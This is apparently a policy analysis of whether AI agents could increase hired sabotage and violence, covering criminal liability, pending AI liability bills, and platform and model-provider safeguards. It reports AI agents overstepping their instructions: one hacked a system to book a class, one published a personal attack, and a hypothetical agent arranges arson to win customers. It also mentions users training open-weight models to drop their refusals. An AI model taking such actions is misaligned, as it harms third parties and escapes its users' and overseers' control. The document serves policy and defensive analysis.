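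The record of hired saboteurs suggests that 80% may be too high. In September 2024, a network run by Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn the premises of a Lithuanian company that makes equipment for Ukraine. Two people made the first attempt. Two others travelled from Spain for the second and failed to set the equipment alight. The network also used an intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban to assess the damage, according to ICCT, so the two attempts involved at least six people. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said the criminals Russia hires "are not reliable, they are not particularly professional", OCCRP reported.

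Those people knew they were doing something illegal. Workers given ordinary errands might be more punctual, but they would have no reason to make a special effort because they would not know that anything important depended on them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to improvise. An agent could revise its plan at any hour, but it would have to learn what had gone wrong from workers who didn't know the plan.

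AI coordination would help more with preparation than with the attack itself. During preparation, a missing piece of information can arrive a day late without ruining anything, but an attack often needs several people to be in the right place at the same time.

### Cheap labour against scarce recruits

People who expect a large rise can cite the number of messages an agent could send, but their best argument is that cheap AI labour would create new instigators. At present, someone who wants a stranger to burn down a building needs criminal contacts or the patience to find them. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI tools that would let one person do the work of a whole cybercrime group. A similar product for hired violence would increase the number of people ordering attacks, and an estimate based on today's gangs and intelligence services would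 not include them.

An AI agent could also stay in touch with a hesitant recruit for months, in his own language and at little cost, until he lost his job or fell out with his family. A human handler gives up on such recruits. RUSI's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, published in October 2026, argues that AI agents able to adapt on their own could make Russia's use of disposable saboteurs cheaper and more persistent. Such agents are also getting cheaper, which weakens the scam bosses' reason for preferring trafficked workers.

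The sceptics answer that handlers' capacity to talk to recruits never limited the number of attacks. An attack needs someone who will risk prison for a stranger, trusts the stranger to pay, and avoids arrest beforehand. Of these, a language model directly changes only trust, and many real recruits trusted a friend or old acquaintance who brought them in.

They also have better data. By the middle of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Hughes and colleagues had found little disruption in the cybercrime underground and advised policymakers not to panic. Agents were mostly doing dull administrative work and running bots. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions of AI in about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. AI came up in 1.04% of the content in the hacking community. The communities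 about attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions altogether, in 0.05% and 0.04% of their content.

This fits the idea that AI helps criminals more with preparing crimes than with carrying them out. But criminals can use a tool without discussing it on a forum, and eight mentions are too few to show much. The data also end in January 2026.

Fraud and hacking may also be misleading comparisons because recruiters for violence seem to have more left to automate. According to Hughes and colleagues, AI changed little in cybercrime partly because cybercriminals already had ready-made scripts and had automated most of their work. Recruiters for violence still seem to do much of their talking themselves. The same study found the largest changes in bot accounts, approach emails and social fraud, the parts of cybercrime that most resemble a recruiter's first messages.

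The sceptics are therefore more convincing about how many people would carry out attacks than about how many would be approached. AI agents could plausibly multiply the number of people who receive an offer and get their questions answered. The number who then carry out an attack would probably grow much less, and how much it grows depends on who is hiring.

### States, gangs, individuals and agents

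States would probably gain the most. They can run their own models, and money is unlikely to stop them. Redlowska calls sabotage "surprisingly cheap" in RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). Arrests do states little harm, and failure may not matter much either. "Even failed or low-impact attacks still achieve Russian objectives", Redlowska says, because they create fear and use up police resources. In the last row of the invented example, a gang would count 20 successes, but a state might consider most of the 200 attempts worth the money.

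A state might run out of willing people, or it might limit its attacks so that its enemies don't feel forced to retaliate. Russia's turn towards better-trained proxies suggests that a shortage of beginners is not its only constraint. It seems plausible that automation would double or triple simple arson and vandalism, but there is much less reason to expect a similar rise in attacks that require skill.

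Gangs have less to gain from automation. They usually want to hurt particular people, and how many depends on the gang's feuds and debts. They also need weapons, and a failed shooting warns the victim and invites revenge. An AI agent might replace some of a gang's recruiters, which would make attacks cheaper to arrange and leave police with fewer people to arrest. Cheaper hiring could lead a gang to order attacks over smaller debts, but automation would probably change who does the recruiting more than how many people get shot.

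The proportional increase could be large for lone individuals, because so few of them can hire anyone now. Some already use chatbots to prepare their own attacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that a man who set fire to a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. According to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, police in Montreal allege that a teenager arrested in late August 2026 used AI in possibly planning an attack on a school. Neither person is known to have hired a stranger.

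An individual would still need money and a model that cooperates, and would probably leave a record with the company that runs the model, so the total number of such attacks would probably stay small. But police often learn about plots from accomplices, and someone who replaced his accomplices with an AI agent would be harder to notice in advance.

Agents acting on their own aims are the hardest case to judge. The argument about handlers' time doesn't apply to them, because no human was trying to recruit anyone. Whether they would add to the number of attacks depends on how often an agent with an ordinary goal would choose to have someone hurt. Agents have broken rules to reach trivial goals. In Australia, a man's AI assistant carried out a hack after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). *The AI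 Criminal Mastermind* reports that another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

Neither agent hired anybody, and violence is a poor way to achieve most goals people give agents. An agent would also need access to money and someone to accept the job. But Axios expects that billions of agents could soon be working for people. If they carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a billion led an agent to try to arrange an attack, there would be about one attempt a day. Ordinary testing could not rule out a rate that high, because a tester would have to run billions of tasks to have a good chance of seeing one case.

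## Who is responsible when the person hired does not know

A man who plans to burn down a rival's warehouse pays a stranger to rent a van for him. That night he drives it to the warehouse and starts the fire. Under English law he is guilty of arson, because he did the act and intended to do it. Whether the stranger has committed a crime depends mostly on what she knew.

### A van hired for an attack

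Someone who helps or encourages another person's crime is an accessory, and English courts can convict an accessory as if she had committed the crime herself. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, writes that the accessory must have intentionally given some help or encouragement. Very little encouragement is enough. In one case, the Court of Appeal accepted that replying "oh goody" on hearing of a planned murder would qualify.

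The mental part is harder to prove. An accessory has to know the essential facts that make the act a crime. The stranger is guilty of nothing if the man told her he was moving furniture, but if he told her about the fire, she can be convicted of arson even if she never went near the warehouse. If she suspected something and deliberately avoided asking, a court may treat her wilful ignorance as knowledge.

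Suppose the man hides a firebomb in the van and pays the stranger to park it beside the warehouse. This time she carries out the attack herself, but without a guilty mind. Under the law, she is an innocent agent and the man is the offender, as if she were a tool he had used. In a sixteenth-century case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. The woman who unknowingly carried a bomb to soldiers in Mykolaiv would also be an innocent agent under English law.

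A child under ten is also an innocent agent in England, even if the child understands exactly what is happening.

### Where an AI agent breaks the chain

If a man tells an AI agent to arrange a fire and the agent hires a stranger to set it, he is about as guilty as if he had hired the stranger himself, because he wanted the fire and used software to get it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no human wanted a fire. The restaurant owner in the earlier example asked an agent for more customers, and the agent chose to have a competitor's building burned. If it hires the stranger to park the van, innocent agency passes responsibility from her to whoever is behind her. But that is a program, which has no legal personhood and, in law, no mind that could be guilty. The owner had no criminal intent either, so no one is criminally responsible for the fire.

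Krook argues that if Replika's chatbot had been human, it would probably have been an accessory to Jaswant Singh Chail's crime. The judge left open whether the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, so Krook goes too far in writing that the judge found it was.

An AI agent can also make prosecution harder when the user is plainly guilty. Conspiracy is a useful charge because it applies before an attack happens, but it requires an agreement between at least two people. A man who plans an arson with an AI agent has not conspired with anyone until a human recruit knowingly agrees to take part.

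Other offences cover much of this conduct. The Serious Crime Act 2007 made it a crime to encourage or assist an offence even if nobody goes on to commit it. Krook writes that helpers generally escape liability if the crime does not go ahead, but he relies on a 2006 Law Commission report that predates the Act.

### Three scenarios

Krook's introduction describes three scenarios. In the first, a user types "make me lots of money", and the agent goes beyond this lawful instruction by hiring people to set up companies and run meetings for what turns out to be an illegal pyramid scheme. In the second, the user has hidden his identity, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed his instructions or departed from them. In the third, agents hire other agents, which then hire people, and those in each branch know only their own part. Krook also analyses a user who openly orders a crime and a group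 of users acting together.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User is unknown | Not liable in practice | Unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents divide the work | Depends on intent | Very unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |

Krook considers five scenarios with four parties each, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which is a tool and can't be liable in any scenario.

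In the scenario with the unknown user, the problem is also more a failure to find that person than a gap in the law. An English court could convict "El Money", the handler in the London arson case, if police could identify and arrest him, and the same would be true if he had used an AI agent. Dividing the work among several agents makes intent harder to prove but does not make the user less guilty. The gap in the law arises when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction.

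### What Krook would change

Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves. A user whose agent was banned could just open a new chat window, and punishing a whole model would affect every other user.

For users, he suggests borrowing from the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous must pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Someone who released an agent with known criminal tendencies or no safeguards would be similarly liable. He also considers a new crime of bypassing a model's safety rules, which he limits in his conclusion to people who do so knowingly. He admits that a broad version could apply to researchers testing a model.

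He proposes strict liability for developers when agents create risks to society as a whole, modeled on the law on chemical spills. Developers would be liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He also wants courts to judge a company by its systems, as Australia's highest court has done. A company with poor testing and weak safety rules could then count as reckless even if none of its managers was.

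The paper is least consistent about workers. Its introduction and conclusion propose strict liability for them where the risk is common knowledge. But according to its section on workers, they must know the essential facts of the crime to be responsible. That section suggests only that courts might come to expect reasonable care from people who take orders from AI agents.

### Whether strict liability would punish honest workers

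Strict liability would probably hold a driver responsible even if they asked what was in a parcel, got a plausible answer and delivered it, which is all that anyone could expect of them. Krook himself notes that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to blame the worker.

Strict liability makes most sense for someone who can prevent the harm. A worker on RentAHuman sees one errand, while the marketplace can see every job the same account has posted. Threatening workers with prison would discourage honest people from taking errands but wouldn't help them recognize which ones to refuse. Requiring workers to take reasonable care is easier to defend. In Krook's example, an AI agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, which would make most people suspicious.

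### Whether developers can foresee an attack

In negligence claims, English courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. This weakens Krook's view that claims against developers would be difficult because an agent's behaviour is hard to predict. No developer could have foreseen that an agent would choose a particular restaurant, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent might hire somebody for something harmful, now that marketplaces exist for the hiring and agents have hacked and deceived people without being told to.

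Under a well-known formula from American law, failing to take a precaution is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that checking all the hiring done by a company's agents would cost £2 million a year. The fire in Leyton did £1.3 million of damage, so by this formula skipping the checks is negligent if they would prevent three such fires a year, but not if they would prevent only one. The calculation also changes if people are likely to die, and courts don't apply the formula mechanically.

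Developers would have two good defences. The first is that a professional is usually not negligent if they follow a practice that responsible colleagues accept and that stands up to logical scrutiny. A company that tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did might therefore avoid liability. The second is that a user who broke the model's safeguards was the true cause of the harm. Krook would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks, so that a company could not benefit from weak safeguards.

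### How much existing law already covers

Arson in England requires only recklessness, not intent. If the restaurant owner saw in the agent's log that it was planning a fire and let it continue, he knowingly took an unreasonable risk. He could be guilty if an unwitting worker then delivered the firebomb. If the worker knew about the fire, the owner would have a better defence, because the law usually treats an adult's free and informed choice as the cause of what follows. The owner could then be guilty only as an accessory, which requires intent.

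Krook overstates how easily users can be held liable when their agents commit a more serious crime than the one they ordered. He says a user would be liable for having foreseen the more serious crime as a possibility, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

Victims can sometimes get compensation even when nobody can be convicted. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A family could also claim for a house that burned down, but the directive does not cover property used only for business, such as a warehouse. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

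Existing law therefore covers nearly all cases in which a human wanted the attack, and some in which a user was reckless. It does not cover cases in which a careful user's agent causes serious harm. Krook considers this gap unjust to the victim and says it removes any deterrent. The objection about injustice is weaker if the victim is compensated, since the law accepts that some accidents involve no crime. The objection about deterrence is a good argument for making developers pay compensation, because they can change how the agent behaves.

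### Bills on developers' liability

Congress had passed none of the main American proposals by early December 2026. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act addresses this problem most directly. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

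The owner of the burned restaurant would be a third party, and the claim would not depend on anyone having intended the fire. But a court might have to decide whether a fire started by a hired person counts as an action of the model. Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, but only for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A third proposal, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping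 Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty would reopen the argument about what a developer can foresee.

According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a court make the deployer pay if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer is roughly the business that puts the model to use. The provision could matter for models from abroad that anyone can download.

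The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill whose approach to users is almost the opposite of Krook's. It would exempt end users altogether and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which would probably not include a single arson.

*SB3444* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield AI developers from liability for critical harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish their safety rules and a transparency report.

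*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt current American law covers agents that act on their own. If it does not, lawsuits cannot replace new rules until Congress or the courts change the law. Europe has a similar debate. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement.

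### Recruits who know what they are doing

A recruit who knowingly sets a fire is guilty of arson whether a human or an AI hired him. In some cases, the court also punishes him for working for a foreign state.

Before 2023, British prosecutors had to rely mainly on spying laws from the first half of the twentieth century. The National Security Act 2023 created offences of sabotage and of preparing certain harmful acts for a foreign power. For these, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or reasonably ought to have known, that he was acting for a foreign power, so a recruit who avoids asking obvious questions can still be guilty.

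The Act allowed the court to punish Dylan Earl for preparing attacks in Mayfair that never took place. Preparation is an offence even for someone acting alone, so the charge would also cover someone whose only accomplice was an AI agent. It would not cover a gang or a man with a private grudge unless a foreign power was involved.

The Act has changed less about how courts treat the people who carry out the attacks. The three men at the Leyton fire did not know the reason for it, and the court sentenced them for arson. Roman Lavrynovych also faced only arson charges. All four got much shorter sentences than Earl, although his other crimes explain part of the difference.

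Prosecutors in other countries have similar reasons to charge recruits only with arson or vandalism. A video and a phone may be enough to prove who lit a fire, but proving that the handler worked for Russia may require secret intelligence, and the recruit may not have known. Some laws were also passed too late to apply. In October 2025 a Paris court convicted four Bulgarians over red hands painted on a Holocaust memorial in May 2024. The court could not treat acting for a foreign power as an aggravating circumstance, because France had only made it one in July 2024.

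### Sweden and the age of responsibility

To punish those who recruit children, Sweden has treated involving a minor in crime as a separate offence since July 2023. In January 2026 the government also proposed lowering the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 13 for the most serious crimes, for a five-year trial period. The change had not taken effect by April.

The proposal would remove one reason for gangs to prefer thirteen-year-olds, but Swedish police and prosecutors, among others, warned that gangs might turn to even younger children.

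Denmark lowered its age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14 in 2010 and raised it back to 15 in 2012. Anna Piil Damm and colleagues at Aarhus University compared children on either side of the change and found no sign that it had deterred fourteen-year-olds from crime. Those affected by the lower age were more likely to reoffend and did worse at school. The study covered ordinary youth crime, and a boy considering €20,000 for a shooting may think differently. The finding still gives reason to doubt that a lower age limit would deter many recruits.

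Research on adults suggests that longer sentences deter crime less than a higher chance of being caught does, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. Many hired proxies are young or desperate for money and may give little thought to how long a sentence they could face.

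## What platforms and model providers can block

Longer prison sentences may deter few recruits, but people can't accept an offer that never reaches them. A step in recruitment is a good chokepoint if most recruitment passes through it, someone there can see and stop it, and recruiters would find it hard to go elsewhere. Phones would be a poor chokepoint because, although nearly every recruit owns one, phone makers can't tell a recruiter's message from anyone else's.

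| Step | Does most recruitment pass through it? | Can someone see and stop it? | Is it costly to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts on large platforms | Much of it | Yes | Yes, because the audience is there |
| Private chats | Most of it | Only in part | No |
| Human-task marketplaces | Almost none so far | Yes | Somewhat, because they have few rivals |
| Companies that run language models | Very little so far | Yes, sometimes including the whole plan | Not for a skilled user |
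| People who receive the offers | Nearly all of it | Yes, if they report it | Yes, because a recruiter has to contact somebody |

### Telegram and the police

RUSI calls Telegram the primary digital tool for recruiting Russia's saboteurs and giving them tasks, though participants at its Warsaw workshop also mentioned Viber, Instagram and the streaming site Twitch. In October 2026 Sahuquillo still described Telegram channels as a usual starting point. Friends also recruit many people, but the chain can begin with one person on Telegram. Only Dylan Earl is known to have dealt with the Wagner accounts before the Leyton warehouse fire. If Telegram had closed those accounts in time, the men he brought in might never have heard of the job.

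Telegram could read much of what recruiters write. End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, but Telegram's ordinary chats don't have it by default, and the company keeps encryption keys on its own servers, according to Burdiak, Monastyrskyi and Tretyakov-Grodzevych. But Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* describes moderation only of public content. A public advertisement for arson breaks Telegram's rules, and a moderator may find it. Once the recruiter and recruit move to a private chat, the company will probably learn of the plan only if one of them complains.

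Telegram's terms require users in the EU, the UK and Australia to be at least 18 (Duong, 2026, *Telegram expands its age eligibility requirement to Australian users*). Handlers still reach teenagers on Telegram, which shows that such a rule does little without an effective age check.

Telegram used to have a reputation for ignoring the authorities. In September 2024, less than a month after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, it said it would give users' IP addresses and phone numbers to the authorities in response to valid legal requests, Fortune (2024) reported. Until then, it had met 14 American requests that year, covering 108 users. By the end of the year, it had met 900, covering 2,253 users, according to SC Media's *Telegram user data sharing with law enforcement ramps up*.

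Telegram gave authorities data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first three months of 2025, about four times the 5,826 of a year earlier (404 Media, *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*). The earlier figure shows that Telegram was already cooperating with some countries before it changed its policy.

A phone number can lead police to a recruit in their own country. It is less useful against a handler in Russia, whom European police can't arrest even if they learn his name. RUSI wants platforms to give police more data, including device identifiers, and to report recruitment channels without waiting for a request.

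### The 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers among these duties. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

RUSI contrasts the 41 million EU users that Telegram declared in February 2024 with an expert estimate of about 75 million. Telegram has since removed its figure from its website and now says only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" as of February 2026. The law requires an updated number every six months, according to the European Commission's answer to the European Parliament. Space War reported that in 2024 the Commission admitted that it doubted Telegram's claims and asked for a precise figure. But Telegram was still not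 on the Commission's list of very large services on 6 November 2026.

Telegram and its critics may be counting different users. The threshold covers only the public parts of a service, not private messaging. WhatsApp joined the list in January 2026 because its Channels feature, which broadcasts to large audiences, had passed 45 million users, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). If the estimate of 75 million includes people who use Telegram only to message friends, fewer than 75 million users count toward the threshold.

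Telegram's number of users could also be higher than the company thinks, because anyone can read a public channel without subscribing. *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) points out that the European Commission's guidance counts anyone exposed to a platform's content. That guidance isn't binding. The Commission can set a binding method but had not done so as of July 2026.

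Adding Telegram to the EU's list of very large online platforms would probably help less than supporters of the move hope. Snapchat and TikTok have been on the list since April 2023, and in 2026 police were still meeting both companies to try to curb recruitment. Telegram already has to act on reports of illegal content, under the supervision of Belgium's regulator. The main gain would be an independent audit, because outsiders can't currently judge how well Telegram acts on those reports.

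Telegram's public moderation figures are hard to reconcile. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found that Telegram recorded about 12,000 moderation decisions in an EU database in the 180 days to 23 July 2026, while WhatsApp Channels recorded more than 194,000. Yet Telegram blocked 19.1 million channels and groups worldwide in the first half of the year, according to Vedomosti's *Telegram заблокировал на 18,6% больше каналов и групп с начала 2026 года* (2026). Many of those may have been spam, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising. An auditor could find out what explains the rest of the gap.

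Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in April 2026 into child abuse material on Telegram (*Investigation into the provider of Telegram*, 2026). Australia's regulator has sued the company for allegedly leaving up pro-terror posts that it knew about (Telecompaper, *Australia takes Telegram to court over terrorist content*). Neither case is about hired violence, but a large penalty would make it more expensive for Telegram to ignore reports of any kind.

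### What Europol's referrals remove

Gangs also recruit on platforms that teenagers use for other things. Theodor Smedius, a Swedish police superintendent, welcomed the police meetings with large platforms but told Euronews that some platforms "still won't come to the table". Some services that young people use fall outside the stricter EU rules, which apply only above a threshold of EU users. Discord says it is well below that threshold, and the gaming platform Roblox passed it only in 2026.

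Europol's main tool for getting material removed is the referral, in which investigators send platforms links to harmful posts and the platforms decide whether the posts break their rules. In one action, investigators from 13 countries referred 17,298 links to terrorist and extremist audio on 40 platforms, and the platforms had removed 77% of the material by the time eucrim, a European law journal, reported on it. In another, announced in November 2026, authorities from 16 countries flagged more than 9,000 links on 47 social media and gaming platforms. Many of these links came from communities that acted out terrorist attacks inside games, according to The Brussels Times' *Violent role-playing in games flagged as tool for terrorism, Europol informs* (2026).

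These figures suggest that platforms usually act when police report specific content. But a recruiter needs an offer to stay up only until the right person replies, perhaps within an hour, whereas a propaganda song can stay online for years. No removal rate for recruitment posts seems to be public, and the speed of removal would matter at least as much as the rate.

### Where recruiters go after a removal

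Telegram's removal campaign is the largest test of displacement so far. Telegram blocked more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025, and about a fifth had links to crime that affects businesses, according to Check Point's *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning*. Vedomosti's total for the first half of 2026 was 18.6% higher than a year earlier, but roughly 30% lower than in the second half of 2025, for which the Check Point and Vedomosti figures together imply about 27 million removals.

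The criminals mostly stayed on Telegram, where the research company Open Measures found that they opened new accounts and renamed their channels (Antipov, 2026, *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов*). Its 2026 sample contained about four times as many suspicious posts as its 2025 sample. Some of the posts offered pay for luring victims on dating sites and appeared in groups that claimed to help people find work in Ukraine. Fraudsters and recruiters of saboteurs therefore seem to use similar job groups, which is another reason to doubt that all of the 20 million suspicious job advertisements Vot Tak counted were for sabotage.

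Leaving Telegram altogether seems to be harder. Check Point reports that one criminal group moved to a smaller messenger in early 2025 but came back because too few of its followers had moved with it. Kaspersky, another security company, sees the first signs of a wider migration, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Finds Telegram Crackdown Squeezes Cybercriminal Networks*. Red Hot Cyber mentions a group of nearly 9,000 members that announced a move. Both security companies sell protection against these criminals, and all this evidence concerns fraud and hacking, so it is an imperfect guide to hired violence.

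Recruiters for violence depend on reaching strangers even more than fraudsters with regular customers do. A handler can talk to an existing recruit on any app, but has to advertise for new ones on platforms they already use. Platforms therefore have the most influence over these advertisements, which they can also read without opening private messages.

Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities, sometimes "quarantines" a community, which leaves it open but puts a warning in front of it and makes it harder to find. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cites a study in which quarantines greatly reduced the number of newcomers but changed existing members' behaviour very little. That would be useful against recruitment, even though it would be a poor result for a campaign against hate speech. The same review reports that when two banned communities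 moved to their own websites, fewer people took part, but some of the content became more extreme.

### Protesters and private chats

Tools that stop recruiters can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. During student protests in Italy, one Telegram account created a national chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. The original chats later closed, and the administrators said Telegram had taken them down. A replacement opened within hours and attracted 1,165 users on its first day. Another group later told its members to move to the encrypted app Signal, according to *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026). If the administrators were right, Telegram disrupted a protest and pushed some protesters to an app where moderators can see less.

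Automatic filters are likely to confuse marches with riots, because a burst of new groups with instructions about where to meet looks much the same in either case. Telegram says that a human moderator has to approve any critical restriction. It blocked an average of more than 100,000 channels and groups a day in the first half of 2026, so each approval would have to be very quick.

Scanning private chats for recruitment attempts could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose people in a country hold 100 million private conversations a month, and 1,000 of them are recruitment attempts. Software that caught 90% of the attempts and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the other conversations would raise 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Staff would have to read all the flagged conversations to find the 900, and careful recruiters could still switch to an app that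 can't be scanned.

Blocking the whole app is the bluntest option. According to Domańska's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*, Russia almost completely cut off access to Telegram in April 2026 as part of a wider censorship campaign. Earlier restrictions had barely affected the app's popularity, and more than 94 million people in Russia still used it in the first quarter. The block doesn't seem to have stopped recruitment for sabotage abroad, since Vot Tak was still finding many suspicious advertisements in May.

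### Duties for human-task marketplaces

Almost no known recruitment for violence goes through human-task marketplaces such as RentAHuman, so they fail the first part of the test today. They could matter more for recruiting unwitting proxies, and setting rules would be easier now, while the market is small.

The most useful rule would be to check the identity of whoever posts a job. If an AI agent posts it, the marketplace would record the person or company responsible for the agent. This wouldn't reveal the purpose of an errand, but it would give police a lead when a worker has unknowingly helped with an attack, and it would make it possible to prosecute some users who would otherwise stay unknown. But honest customers would lose some privacy, and the marketplace would have to keep their documents safe. That is a real concern, because RentAHuman left internal data unprotected.

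Telling workers that their employer is software would probably prevent less harm, since many of RentAHuman's applicants don't seem to mind. It could still help a worker who becomes suspicious, because he would know to ask who is behind the agent. But the disclosure labels would have to be more accurate than RentAHuman's early ones.

A human reviewer could also check every job that sends a worker to a place or a person. About 378 of the May 2026 listings involved physical work. At five minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in about 32 hours. Simple automatic rules did well against crude fraud in the February data, but spotting a job posted by a stalker takes more judgement. A reviewer could ask the poster what the results are for. If the market grew a thousandfold, software would have to do most of the sorting and leave the doubtful jobs to people.

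Little currently forces a marketplace to do any of this. The Digital Services Act exempts small firms from many of its duties for platforms, and RentAHuman has a staff of three. A rule based on the kind of work, rather than the number of staff or users, would avoid that problem.

### What model providers can see

No recruiter for violence is known to have run an operation through a language model, so the companies that run the models currently see very little recruitment. They would see more if AI agents began recruiting and directing people. Telegram would see only the messages between the agent and the recruit, which might look friendly. The model's provider could also see the instruction to have a building burned, the agent's notes on who seemed willing, and the commands it sent to other programs.

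Model providers forbid violence in their usage rules and train their models to refuse requests that break those rules. They use automated checks and human staff to look for suspicious accounts, which they can close. Some also publish threat reports so that other companies can look for the same people.

Refusals are the easiest of these measures to test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested several chatbots, and most did poorly. Even a successful refusal stops only one request. ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway.

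Account monitoring should be more likely to catch an AI handler. Such a handler is useful because it can hold many conversations, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice it. If each conversation had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, five conversations would set one off about 5% of the time, and 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the chances are independent, which is too optimistic. A filter that misses one friendly conversation will probably miss many similar ones, as happened with the simulated romance scams. Checking the agent's instructions as well as its messages would be more likely to work.

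Closing an account may not be enough either, because the user can open another, as the attacker in British Columbia did. A provider that finds a plan for violence has to decide whether to tell the police, and it will sometimes be wrong. ChatGPT has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's list. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them each year, police would receive about 16,000 reports on people such as novelists, worried parents and users who were joking.

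Threat reports can't show how well monitoring works, because they describe only the accounts that a company found. A better test would be to stage a recruitment operation with actors as the recruits and measure how long the provider took to stop it. No such test seems to be public.

The EU may soon require somewhat more openness. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors and public security, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). Because the designation covers ChatGPT as a search service, it may have little effect on agents that other companies build with OpenAI's models.

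### Models that nobody can switch off

All of these safeguards depend on the model running on the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer can't read the conversations on that copy, close the user's account or take the model back. Users can also train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

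Extra training can make even a small open-weight model persuasive, so providers' safeguards mainly hinder people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves. Withholding or banning new open-weight models would not remove the copies people already have, and it would take a useful tool away from researchers and small companies.

An agent on a private computer still needs accounts on Telegram or another platform to contact people, and usually a way to pay, so the other chokepoints apply to it too.

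### The people who receive the offers

Encryption can hide a recruiter's message from the platform and the police, but the person who receives it can still read and report it. Reporting therefore works on every app, whether a human or an AI agent wrote the message, and requires no surveillance of other users. But people who want the job won't report it, so the police depend on reports from those who refuse.

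Ukraine's SBU runs the best-known reporting system, a free phone line and a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man". Telegram is a sensible place for the chatbot because 90% of Ukrainians used the app in October 2024, and they can report an offer in the same app where they received it. By April 2025 the chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports of attempted recruitment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. An adviser to the head of the SBU said authorities had detained more than 600 people over the previous year and a half.

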